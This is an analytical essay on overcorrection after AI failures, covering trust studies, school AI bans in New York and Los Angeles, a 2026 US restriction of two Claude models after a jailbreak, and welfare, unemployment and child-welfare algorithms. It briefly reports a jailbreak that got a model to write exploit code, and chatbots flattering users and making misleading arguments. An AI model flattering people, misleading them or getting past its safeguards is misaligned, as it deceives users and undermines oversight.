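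The two results may differ partly because of what participants could see. Leffrang and colleagues showed the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods next to every forecast, so people could tell that one bad round was unusual. Players in the betting game had no such record and had seen only ten ordinary answers, on average about seven of them correct, before the five confident mistakes. Those mistakes also undermined the signal players were using to decide when to believe the AI.

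Early errors may do more lasting damage to trust than later ones. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* describes research in which early errors reduced trust in an AI system more than late ones did, even if the system was accurate afterwards. A steep early fall in trust can be reasonable, because one failure is a large part of a short record. But if the system hasn't changed, someone who has seen 17 successes and 3 failures should reach the same estimate of its reliability whatever order they came in. If the system has been improving, early failures should count for less than late ones. In either case, trusting the system less after 20 results because the failures came first is an overcorrection.

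People also have to notice a system's errors to form a bad first impression of it. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) found that early mistakes affected trust only among users who knew the subject. This could complicate oversight, because the people best able to catch a system's errors would also be the most likely to lose trust in it after the first few.

Losing trust in an AI can make people's work worse in the short run. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), participants who did worse because they followed an AI's advice relied on it less in the next task. Their next prediction also tended to be less accurate, because the AI predicted better than they did on average.

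Recovery isn't always a good sign either. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people's ratings of a robot that helps with bathing fell when it began to make errors, then returned almost to their starting level while the errors continued. The researchers couldn't say why, but they raise the possibility that the errors seemed minor. The recovery was sensible if that was the reason, but if people had got used to the errors, they were becoming worse at overseeing the robot.

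### Why people who quit stay away

In all of these experiments, people kept seeing the system's output whether or not they relied on it. Outside the laboratory, someone who stops using a system usually stops seeing evidence about it, so trust probably recovers less after people quit than it did in the experiments.

This is the hot stove effect, which Denrell and March described in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and afterwards avoids cold stoves too. Denrell and March show that the effect biases learners against new and risky options in particular, even if the learners don't dislike novelty or risk.

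Suppose many people try a tool that is right 90% of the time, and each of them drops it for good at its first failure. The chance of ten uses without a failure is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so about 65% of users will have dropped the tool within ten uses. On average, those users will have seen it succeed only 64% of the time. Even if they all report their experience accurately, their reports will make the tool seem much less reliable than it is.

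If these users are right 80% of the time on their own, dropping the tool at its first failure nearly doubles their expected errors over 1,000 tasks, from 100 to about 199.

More patience would help, but it has a cost of its own. Compare the same tool with one that is right only 70% of the time, which these users would be better off without:

| When users drop the tool | Share who drop the 90% tool within ten uses | Share who drop the 70% tool within ten uses |
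|---|---|---|
| at the first failure | 65% | 97% |
| at the second failure | 26% | 85% |
| at the third failure | 7% | 62% |

Waiting for a third failure prevents most wrongful rejections of the good tool, but it leaves 38% of users still relying on the bad one after ten tries. Denrell and March make the general point that slower learning protects good options from hasty rejection but makes people persist longer with poor ones. The right amount of patience depends on how much harm an error does. Giving a tool a third or fourth chance does little harm if it drafts emails, but that may not be true if it reads head scans.

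Few people in Ryser and colleagues' survey described anything like dropping a tool forever at its first mistake, but a milder form of the bias remains when people only cut back. Denrell's later analysis also shows that the bias grows with the variability of early experience. In his example, making the results five times as variable makes the average underestimate five times as large. The bias may be especially large for language models, because they can do one task very well and the next badly, so a new user's first few results depend heavily on which tasks they happen to try.

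People who have stopped using an AI system still hear about it from colleagues, reviews and the news, which could correct their view. But secondhand evidence can have the same bias. Denrell points out that when buyers avoid products with poor reviews, those products attract few new reviews, so undeserved bad ratings last longer than undeserved good ones. Similarly, if the first two people in an office to try an AI assistant have bad luck with it, their colleagues may avoid it, leaving few new experiences to correct the bad impression.

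### When the system improves

So far the tool's reliability has stayed fixed. If it improves, even a correct decision to quit can turn into a mistake.

Suppose a tool gets 20% of cases wrong and the person using it would get only 10% wrong alone. The person is right to drop it. Now suppose that each year's new version makes half as many errors as the last. After one year, the tool is as good as the person. After three years, it gets only 2.5% of cases wrong. If the person handles 1,000 cases a year and never tries the tool again, they will by then be making about 75 avoidable errors a year, and they won't learn this from their own experience. The faster the tool improves, the sooner their old judgment becomes wrong and the more avoidable errors they make each year.

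People who kept using the tool would also be slow to notice an improvement if they weighed old and new results equally, as the Beta model does. After 100 uses at 80% reliability, a user who then saw 20 uses without an error would raise their estimate only to about 83%, while someone who quit before those 20 uses would still be at 80%.

Current AI products do change this quickly. Respondents to Ryser and colleagues' survey described their experiences up to January 2025, with models that are now nearly two years old. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5 in their first experiments but had to switch to GPT-5 for the fourth because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

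In comparable conversations, GPT-5 flattered people 8% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. But when the researchers told it to argue for a wrong answer, it made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, up from 66%. Someone who had given up on GPT-4.5 because of its flattery would have had good reason to try GPT-5, but not to assume that its arguments were trustworthy.

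## How institutions swing between adoption and bans

Most people in these studies changed their trust in small steps, but schools and governments more often go straight from permitting a system to banning it, and sometimes back again. An institution can overcorrect even if everyone in it judges the system accurately, because its decisions also depend on who would be blamed, what the public is talking about, which rules it can enforce and what its leaders could gain.

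### Why institutions overreact when their members don't

Suppose a hospital's board believes, correctly, that its radiologists miss eight bleeds a year without scan-reading software and three with it. If the board keeps the software, three families can say that a machine it bought missed a bleed. If it drops the software, five more patients a year are harmed, but their cases look like ordinary medical error, and nobody can tell which five the software would have caught. A board that wants to avoid blame will drop the software even though it knows the software reduces misses. Lehner and Yeo's hypothetical hospital had the same incentive. Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) argues that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains.

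A ban that follows a visible harm could be an attempt to avoid blame or a proportionate response. Better evidence of blame avoidance would be private estimates showing that decision-makers thought the system they dropped was the safer option. Another sign would be an institution changing course when the law changed who was liable, without any new information about the system.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how publicity about a danger can also reinforce itself. People judge how common a danger is partly by how easily they can recall an example, so a much-reported failure seems common. They also treat other people's alarm as information, and those with doubts may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. Each new expression of alarm then makes the next more likely. Suppose someone knows of 95 successes and 5 failures, then reads ten stories about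 one new failure. If they count each story as a separate failure, they will estimate the system's reliability at 86% instead of 94%.

A researcher could test for a cascade by checking whether demands for a ban rose with news coverage while the number of incidents stayed flat, or whether people were less alarmed in anonymous surveys than in public. Such evidence would show how the alarm spread, but not that it was mistaken, because true warnings can spread the same way.

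Bans are also easier to announce and enforce than limits on use. A school can announce "No AI on school laptops" in one sentence and enforce much of it the same day with a web filter. A rule that students may use AI to check a draft but not to write one requires training, and teachers have to judge whether each essay complies. If institutions choose bans for this reason, we would expect what they ban to depend more on what they can enforce than on what is dangerous.

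Finally, officials may gain from doing too much. The political scientist Moshe Maor, in *Policy Overreaction* (2012), defined overreactions as policies whose social costs exceed their benefits. In later work he argued that leaders sometimes choose a disproportionate response deliberately, for instance to reassure the public. The best evidence for this would be records showing that officials knew a narrower measure would work but chose a broader one for its effect on the public. A rise in their popularity would be weak evidence, since good policies can be popular too. A policy can be an overreaction in Maor's sense without being an overcorrection, because it may not respond to any failure.

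### AI in schools

New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on its devices and networks in January 2023, a few weeks after Los Angeles did the same. According to Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*, a spokesperson cited "negative impacts on student learning" and concerns about whether the chatbot's answers were safe and accurate. The department was responding more to what ChatGPT might do to schoolwork than to anything that had gone wrong.

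Nothing replaced the chatbot in class, and students could still use it on their own devices and networks. Adam Stevens, a history teacher in Brooklyn, called the block counterproductive. He suggested that a class could work out together how to improve ChatGPT's answer to an essay question.

Four months later the schools chancellor, David Banks, reversed course. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, he wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what generative AI could do for students and teachers, and promised to support schools in exploring it. He also called the initial caution justified. The two positions are consistent, since a temporary block can give a school system time to learn about a product that is only about five weeks old.

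New York's restriction was milder than it looked. Banks explained that the department had put ChatGPT on the same restricted list as YouTube, Netflix and Roblox, and that schools could request access. The step led to more than 1,000 news articles. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) recounts that Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon had their own bans. The timing fits two explanations: these districts may have copied New York, as a cascade would predict, or they may have looked at the same chatbot and reached the same conclusion.

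Both cities have since swung back toward restriction:

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to January 2023 | blocks ChatGPT, but schools can request access | blocks ChatGPT |
| May to August 2023 | chancellor promises to "embrace" it | superintendent considers a more permissive policy |
| before September 2026 | draft guidance leaves most student use to teachers | students aged 13 and over may use AI under supervision, after a lesson on digital citizenship |
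| September 2026 | one-year moratorium through eighth grade, limited use in high school | blocks generative AI for all students on district devices |

New York City Public Schools (2026) released the more permissive guidance on March 24. Parents objected strongly, and by June the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, had conceded that the draft "missed the mark". Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*, credits parents with forcing the change and notes that a majority of the City Council had already endorsed a pause. Samuels later said that the March guidelines had already barred teachers from using AI for grading, so Hidalgo goes too far when he writes that they restricted nothing.

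The moratorium that followed on September 2 covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the city's public school students, from classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade. It applies to "student-facing" generative AI, meaning tools students use themselves. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) lists exceptions, including assistive technology for students with disabilities and tools for students learning English. Up to 50,000 high school students can join supervised pilots of five AI programs. Teachers can still plan lessons with AI. The city is also banning companion chatbots in every grade and switching off the AI in more than 38 programs that schools already had.

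The city's documents present the moratorium mainly as a way to protect learning. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* warns that generative AI can be inaccurate or biased and can help students skip thinking they need to do themselves. It adds that younger children need human interaction and hands-on learning. None of these concerns depends on a product breaking down, since even an AI tutor that never made a mistake could do too much of a child's thinking.

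Some supporters did point to failures, but mostly those of other technology or earlier policy. State Senator Jabari Brisport said that legislators had acted on cellphones only after more than a decade of evidence of harm, and that he was glad not to wait that long again. Assemblymember Jo Anne Simon cited a report on misconduct by OpenAI's models from METR, which evaluates AI systems. That report is a reason for caution about giving AI agents access to computer systems, but it is much weaker evidence about a reading tutor, unless the tutor can act on its own in similar ways.

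At the press conference, Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students, except for research sponsored by companies that stood to profit. His objection is a serious argument for making the companies prove that their products help students. The broader research on AI and learning is mixed. According to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026), some studies found that personalized AI tutors improved learning, while others linked AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking. Education Week (2026) also reports arguments that restrictions protect students' privacy and can push companies to remove the worst features of their products.

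Opponents of the ban argue that schools are the best place to learn to use AI, because teachers can offer support and set limits. They also say the ban deprives children of skills they will need after graduation (Gould, 2026, *NYC students face AI ban in new school year*). This argument is stronger for a fifteen-year-old than for a six-year-old, and the policy also treats older and younger students differently.

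New York City responded to public pressure, but it gave campaigners less than the complete two-year moratorium they had asked for. Asked about this in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), Mamdani answered that one year would allow the city to evaluate the policy and then extend or amend it. If the city had deliberately done more than it thought necessary to please voters, it would more likely have met or exceeded the campaigners' demands.

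The city may learn less in that year than Mamdani suggests. All five pilots are in high schools, so they won't show much about whether a reading program helps a seven-year-old. According to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026), officials also admitted they had little hard data on how much schools were using AI, which makes it hard to compare results before and after the moratorium. Unless the coalition of students, educators, parents and experts due to make recommendations in April 2027 draws on evidence from elsewhere, it may have nearly as little evidence on the younger grades as there was before.

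Los Angeles adopted a broader ban, which barred students from using generative AI on district devices. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that administrators acted on their own authority, in the spirit of the school board's June vote to limit screen time. Members of a board committee learned of the ban from staff on September 2, at a meeting where parents had come to demand a moratorium.

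That secrecy is evidence that officials weren't seeking political gain, because they can't win credit for a ban nobody knows about. It also makes it less likely that they were copying New York, although news of the ban came out only hours after New York's announcement. The administrators' explanation is more plausible. They had a mandate to reduce screen time, and they had software that could block a whole category of websites and apps.

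The district gave other reasons too. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* reports that its chief academic officer, Pia Sadaqatmal, described AI as an emerging technology and said the district wanted to keep teaching and learning at the center of its decision. A spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the block would stay in place while the district reviewed instructional use and safeguards. Like New York's policy, the block is a precaution rather than a response to a particular failure. It is broader, however, because it removes access for older students whom the district had previously allowed to use AI under supervision.

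The filter covers an estimated 378,000 students but applies to a personal device only if the student has signed in with a district account, so students with their own laptops can still use a chatbot for homework, where no teacher is watching. *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (LAist, 2026) reports that reactions were mixed. The district plans to survey parents, students and staff about how it should use AI (Yu, 2026, *LAUSD wants to hear from parents*).

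In November, the district also had to consider Google's announcement that schools could not use its search engine unless they opted in to AI. *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026) reports that the district was reviewing the announcement. If Google keeps that condition, the district will have to allow some AI or lose a basic research tool, so even a ban enforced by software may be hard to maintain.

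### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. It did so because of a jailbreak, a way of prompting an AI model that gets around its safeguards. The two models share an underlying system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity.

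Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the government issued an export control directive on June 12 that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic cut off all users because it couldn't reliably check their nationality.

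Users still had Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors. Anthropic tested several of these and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities and that all of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If these findings are correct, the withdrawal deprived defenders of Mythos 5 without depriving attackers of the ability that had caused the alarm. Anthropic wanted the order lifted, but others could check its findings by testing the same models.

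The government let some US organizations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1, almost three weeks after the withdrawal.

Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic promised the government early access to powerful new models, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a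 common scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are.

The Amazon report gave the government only weak evidence of a serious flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, because the jailbreak it described was narrow and Anthropic had said at launch that some jailbreaks were probably unavoidable. For example, if officials thought there was a 10% chance that the safeguards were badly flawed, the report should have raised that estimate to only about 14%. This assumes that researchers would find a narrow jailbreak within days 90% of the time if the safeguards were badly flawed and 60% of the time if they were sound.

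The best argument for the order is that even a 14% chance could justify a short pause if a wider jailbreak would help people attack banks or power grids. An attacker can repeat a successful jailbreak at will, and officials couldn't know on the first day whether the technique would work on more dangerous requests. The government may also have had undisclosed evidence. By the end of June it had received a stronger safeguard and new commitments from Anthropic, and its own researchers had tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says those researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

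The scope of the order is harder to defend. A jailbreak works equally well for Americans and foreigners, so barring only foreigners would have left many potential attackers with access while cutting off Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government seems to have used export controls, which restrict foreign access, because they were the tool it had. The order became a worldwide shutdown only because Anthropic could not apply it selectively. Of the four explanations for overreaction, the convenience of a blunt measure fits this case best.

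Masnick (2026), in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, also sees politics behind the order. He objects that the government acted without due process and points to its existing dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of the company's models. The dispute gives officials a possible motive but doesn't show that this motive influenced the order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that sets out a transparent process based on technical facts.

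The order looks like an overcorrection in how much it covered. It is less clear that it lasted too long, since the government lifted it within three weeks, after testing.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tried to build a fair algorithm for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). The city had good reason to be careful because the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, a scandal that brought down the national government in 2021.

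The model, called Smart Check, did not use an applicant's nationality or sex. But in the city's tests, an early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. To correct this, developers gave some of the training cases more weight, and the city then piloted the model on live applications in 2023. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than people without Dutch nationality, and women more often than men. It also did no better than caseworkers at picking out the applications that deserved investigation.

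The city abandoned the model that November and left the decisions to its caseworkers. An advisory council that included welfare recipients had opposed the project from the start, partly because it treated people who needed help as suspects, an objection that would apply even to an accurate and unbiased model.

It is unclear whether withdrawal made the process fairer, because much less is known about the caseworkers' bias than about the model's. The early version of the model was trained on the results of past investigations, which people had chosen and carried out, so its errors may reflect their habits. The errors could also have other causes, such as too few cases from some groups in the records. To find out whether withdrawal made the process fairer, the city would need to investigate a random sample of applications and compare how often caseworkers and the model would have wrongly flagged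 people in each group.

Withdrawing the model was reasonable because the pilot was meant to test whether it was an improvement, and it showed no clear benefit to set against the risk of new errors. That reasoning holds even if the caseworkers were biased too. Critics can fairly object that the city may never have held its staff to the same standard. The pilot also covered only about 1,600 applications, so some of the reversal in bias could have been chance, and another round of adjustment might have helped. The withdrawal would become an overcorrection if the city treated the result as proof that no such model could ever work. Other agencies might make that mistake when deciding about very different tools, such as child-welfare screening.

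### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Michigan waited too long to stop using MiDAS, a system that could accuse people of unemployment fraud without anyone reviewing the case. The state's unemployment agency began using it in October 2013. One of its methods spread a person's earnings evenly over three months, so someone who had worked for six weeks, lost the job and then properly claimed benefits could appear to have been working and claiming at the same time.

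MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If they didn't answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty. They then had to repay the benefits, plus interest and a penalty of four times the amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

In 2015, Michigan's unemployment insurance agency stopped letting its MiDAS software decide fraud cases by itself and returned those decisions to staff. A later state review found that 85% of the software's 40,195 fully automated fraud findings were wrong, or about 34,000. Of another 22,589 findings that involved staff, 44% were wrong. The state refunded millions of dollars and agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit over the false accusations.

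The evidence in Michigan was far stronger than in the other cases. Across tens of thousands of reviewed cases, fraud findings were wrong 85% of the time, which is enough to outweigh any plausible prior belief about the system. The fault was also built into the procedure, which would have kept producing false accusations until somebody changed it.

The alternative, involving staff, was also better, although it wasn't good. The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, though the cases they handled may have differed from the rest. The agency could also have checked the facts before accusing anyone. It would have recovered some money later, but the false accusations caused harm that a refund years later couldn't fully repair, because people had lost wages in the meantime and some had gone bankrupt.

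Unemployment fraud is real, and software can search more records than staff can, which is a good reason to use it to find cases worth checking. Michigan didn't rule this out when it stopped the automatic findings. It stopped the system from punishing people without review, which was the part that had failed.

The delay of nearly two years also shows a limit of the blame explanation. Institutions overreact to harm from using a system when that harm is visible and the harm from not using it is hidden. In Michigan, the harm from use was also hidden, because it fell on people scattered across the state whom the agency had just labeled as cheats and who often didn't know that software had accused them. Until lawyers and journalists connected the cases, officials had little to fear from leaving MiDAS on.

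## What withdrawal has cost where it was measured

Michigan's unemployment agency was right to hand fraud decisions back to its staff. The staff also made many mistakes, but the software on its own had been wrong about twice as often. The cost of withdrawing a system is how much worse the results are with its replacement than they would have been if the system had stayed. In Michigan, that cost was probably negative. It can be high even for a system that makes many mistakes, if its replacement makes more.

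Researchers can't observe the same hospital with and without a system at the same time, so they look for a comparison, such as a neighboring country that kept the system or a group of families picked by lot. Few AI withdrawals offer one. Some of the best evidence comes from the introduction of new systems, but it applies to withdrawal only if removing a system reverses the effects of adding it. It might not, because staff who have used a tool for years may have lost the habits they relied on before, or may retain what they learned from it.

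### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after finding a bug that let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and on March 31 OpenAI blocked access from Italy. Besides objecting to the leak, the authority said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. Service returned on April 28, after OpenAI added age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

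Italy's ban came without warning and applied only within the country, so economists could compare changes in Italians' work with changes in their neighbors' work. They began with GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, because it records every change.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after the withdrawal, but that figure comes from one measure in one group. Among users who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of publishing a new software release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%, and the drop was gone by the third working day. Three broader measures of activity showed no clear change in this group, and none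 of the four measures did among other users. This is weak evidence, because eight independent tests of an effect that doesn't exist would produce at least one "significant" result about a third of the time.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced that paper with a larger study of more than 36,000 users over the four working days before the ban and the four after. They found no significant change in overall output, though they couldn't rule out a fall of about 4%. But Italians closed about a third fewer reported bugs and other issues. Users with newer accounts became slightly more likely to produce something on a given day, and projects accepted more of their changes.

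Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing beginner programmers down with mistakes they couldn't spot. They cite a test in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. If they are right, the ban briefly helped these programmers.

A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), contradicts those findings. It followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after. Losing ChatGPT reduced coding activity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When ChatGPT came back, reviews and discussion of code rose by 9.6%. The output of less experienced programmers depended on it most.

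Bonabi and colleagues point out that software goes through rounds of design, coding and testing, so a few days may be too short to see the effect of losing a tool. That is a good reason to give the result from their longer window more weight. But a longer window also leaves more time for something else to happen only in Italy, which would look like an effect of the ban. The studies also used different measures. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured whether a user did anything on a given day and how often projects accepted the work, while Bonabi and colleagues measured the volume of activity. A beginner could submit less code and have more of it accepted.

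If GitHub activity tracks the amount of work done, a 6.4% drop over a month of 20 working days is about a day and a quarter of lost work per programmer. That loss came from withdrawing one chatbot while other tools remained available, including GitHub Copilot, which completes code as people type.

Many Italians also looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, Google's relative index of searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, was 52 points higher than Kreitmeir and Raschky expected from the pattern elsewhere in the EU. It averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals where a user is, rose by about 9%. Searches don't show how many people got through, and Tor users are a small and unusual group. But if people did evade the block, the studies underestimate the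 harm a fully effective ban would have done, and the ban protected fewer people's data than it seemed to.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much of each firm's work generative AI could do, then compared the share prices of Italian firms with those of similar firms elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, the more exposed Italian firms lost about 9% of their value relative to less exposed ones, and small and new firms did worst.

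That 9% is too large to be the value of four weeks' lost work. If a firm's shares cost 15 times its yearly profit, losing a whole month's profit would reduce its value by about 0.6%. Investors may have feared that Italy would regulate AI harshly for years, which would fit the paper's finding that prices didn't noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. But the same pattern would appear if something unrelated had hurt these firms that spring. Bertomeu and colleagues also found no significant change in the Italian market as a whole, so the 9% describes a gap between firms and can't be read as a loss to the country.

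The evidence on financial analysts is cleaner because it compares analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who cover the same company. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the ban and that their forecasts became less accurate. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian shares also widened, a sign that traders were less sure what the shares were worth.

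Overall, the ban did real but modest economic harm, some of it in return for changes OpenAI made to its product within a month. Data on code and share prices can't measure what those changes were worth to parents or to people whose data had been used without permission. A similar ban would presumably do more harm now that programmers depend on AI much more heavily.

### A child-welfare trial in Colorado

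*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) used a randomized trial to measure what a large Colorado county gained by having a child welfare algorithm. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers there go through new reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. They can visit only about 30% of the families. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children.

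For some families, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. It predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years, based mostly on the family's history with the agency, nearly all of which the workers could have looked up themselves. The score did not reflect the new allegation, and nobody had to follow it. For the other families, the team saw no score and worked as it always had. That group shows roughly what would have happened if the county had withdrawn the tool.

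Grimon and Mills then counted the children's later hospital visits anywhere in the state:

| Type of hospital visit | Visits per 1,000 children without the tool | Estimated change with the tool | Chance of so large a difference if the tool had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| high priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 543 | −69 | 11% |
| injury | 166 | −34 | 7% |
| avoidable emergency-room visit | 137 | −16 | 34% |
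| exposure to drugs or alcohol | 79 | −34 | 6% |
| assault or self-harm | 15 | −5 | 14% |
| maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 12 | −2 | 59% |

All six measures of harm fell, but none of the changes is convincing alone. For example, the tool seems to have prevented about one injury visit in five, but the data are consistent with anything from 71 fewer visits per 1,000 children to 3 more. When Grimon and Mills combined the six measures into one index, harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a 4.6% probability of a difference that large arising by chance. They had registered the six measures in advance but not the index, and a simple count of separate visits gives a weaker result (13% fewer, with a 10% probability of a difference that large arising by chance). The share of children with the worst records of harm fell by 60%, which is much less likely to be chance, but they hadn't registered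 that comparison either.

With the score available, the workers investigated no more families overall and no more of the high-scoring children, so they were not simply following it. But they found injured children more often when they investigated, and the children they decided not to visit went on to have fewer hospital visits of these kinds. They also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills think that because of the score, the teams did not have to piece together a family's past and had more time to think about what was new. They also estimated that investigating whichever children scored highest would have worked no better than having workers use the tool, even on assumptions that favored the algorithm.

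The trial gives decent evidence that taking this tool away from these teams would have harmed some children. It gives much less evidence about racial bias, the main worry about such tools, because only 170 of the children were Black. Teams with the tool investigated far fewer low-scoring Black children, which is encouraging, but some of the groups in that comparison had little more than 20 children. An earlier draft of the paper also reported a highly significant narrowing of health gaps between disadvantaged children and others. Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to a problem with a statistical command, and the corrected differences could be due to chance.

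### Oregon's decision

Oregon dropped its child-welfare algorithm at the end of June 2022, while researchers could still have measured its effects. The decision came weeks after Associated Press (2022) reported Carnegie Mellon University research on a different tool, used since 2016 in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The research showed that, in its first years, Allegheny's tool flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for investigation. According to a summary by the NCJA, an association of criminal justice agencies, the tool suggested investigating nearly a third of cases involving Black children and less than 21% of those involving white children.

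The same research found that Allegheny's social workers, who disagreed with the tool about a third of the time, had reduced the gap. The findings therefore showed oversight working as well as bias in the software. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* lists a reply by the Carnegie Mellon researchers to inaccuracies in an AP report on their work.

The county also reports that before it had the tool, staff investigated 48% of the lowest-risk cases and did not investigate 27% of the highest-risk ones. The risk levels presumably come from the same kind of model as the tool, in which case these figures show only that staff decisions differed from the model's ratings, not that the decisions were worse.

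The timing of Oregon's decision suggests algorithmic transference, in which distrust of one system carries over to another. Ho and Burke (2022) report in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* that Senator Ron Wyden contacted the department about racial bias after the story appeared and welcomed the change. The department said it wanted to reduce disparities and had long been considering a new screening process that the algorithm wouldn't work with. It refused to say what disparities it had found in its own tool.

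Some doubt was reasonable, because Oregon had modeled its tool on Allegheny's. But Oregon's version used only the agency's own records, and its designers had added a "fairness correction" meant to address racial bias. Allegheny's numbers were a good reason to check whether the correction worked. If officials checked and found that it didn't, they may have made the right decision but explained it badly.

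The Colorado result is not a reliable estimate of what Oregon lost. The team that built Colorado's tool also built Allegheny's, so the trial is, if anything, better evidence about the Allegheny tool, which Oregon was reading about, than about Oregon's own. In Colorado, teams discussed each case together, while in Oregon hotline workers used the tool. The Colorado county is also 92% white, so it is a poor place to test the concern Oregon gave as its reason for withdrawing its tool.

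The most important difference is that Oregon replaced its algorithm with Structured Decision Making, a screening process that many other agencies use, while Colorado's comparison group had no such replacement. The new process may be better or worse than the algorithm, and Ho and Burke mention no comparison of the two. Oregon could have compared them cheaply by calculating the old scores for another year, without showing them to anyone, and checking which children each method would have missed.

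### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis prediction in hospitals is a test of whether one bad product should discredit a whole class. Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, kills many hospital patients, and early treatment helps. In 2018 Epic, whose patient-record software many American hospitals use, released a model that warned staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals turned it on.

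In 2021, an independent check of 38,455 hospital stays found that a sepsis prediction model performed poorly. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarizes the results: the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Its AUROC was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a 63% chance of getting a higher risk score than one who didn't, compared with 50% if scores were random.

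Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 70 develop sepsis. With that accuracy, the model would alert staff to about 23 of the 70 and raise about 158 false alarms. Switching it off would spare staff those false alarms. The hospital would lose at most 23 useful warnings, and fewer if doctors already suspected sepsis in some of those patients, so dropping this product probably did little harm.

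Dropping the idea of sepsis alerts could be expensive. Two other systems have been linked to fewer deaths, though by studies with serious weaknesses:

- *TREWS*, at five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjusting for differences between patients. But every hospital in this comparison had the system. The study compares fast responses with slow ones, and staff may have responded fastest to the patients who were easiest to recognize and treat.
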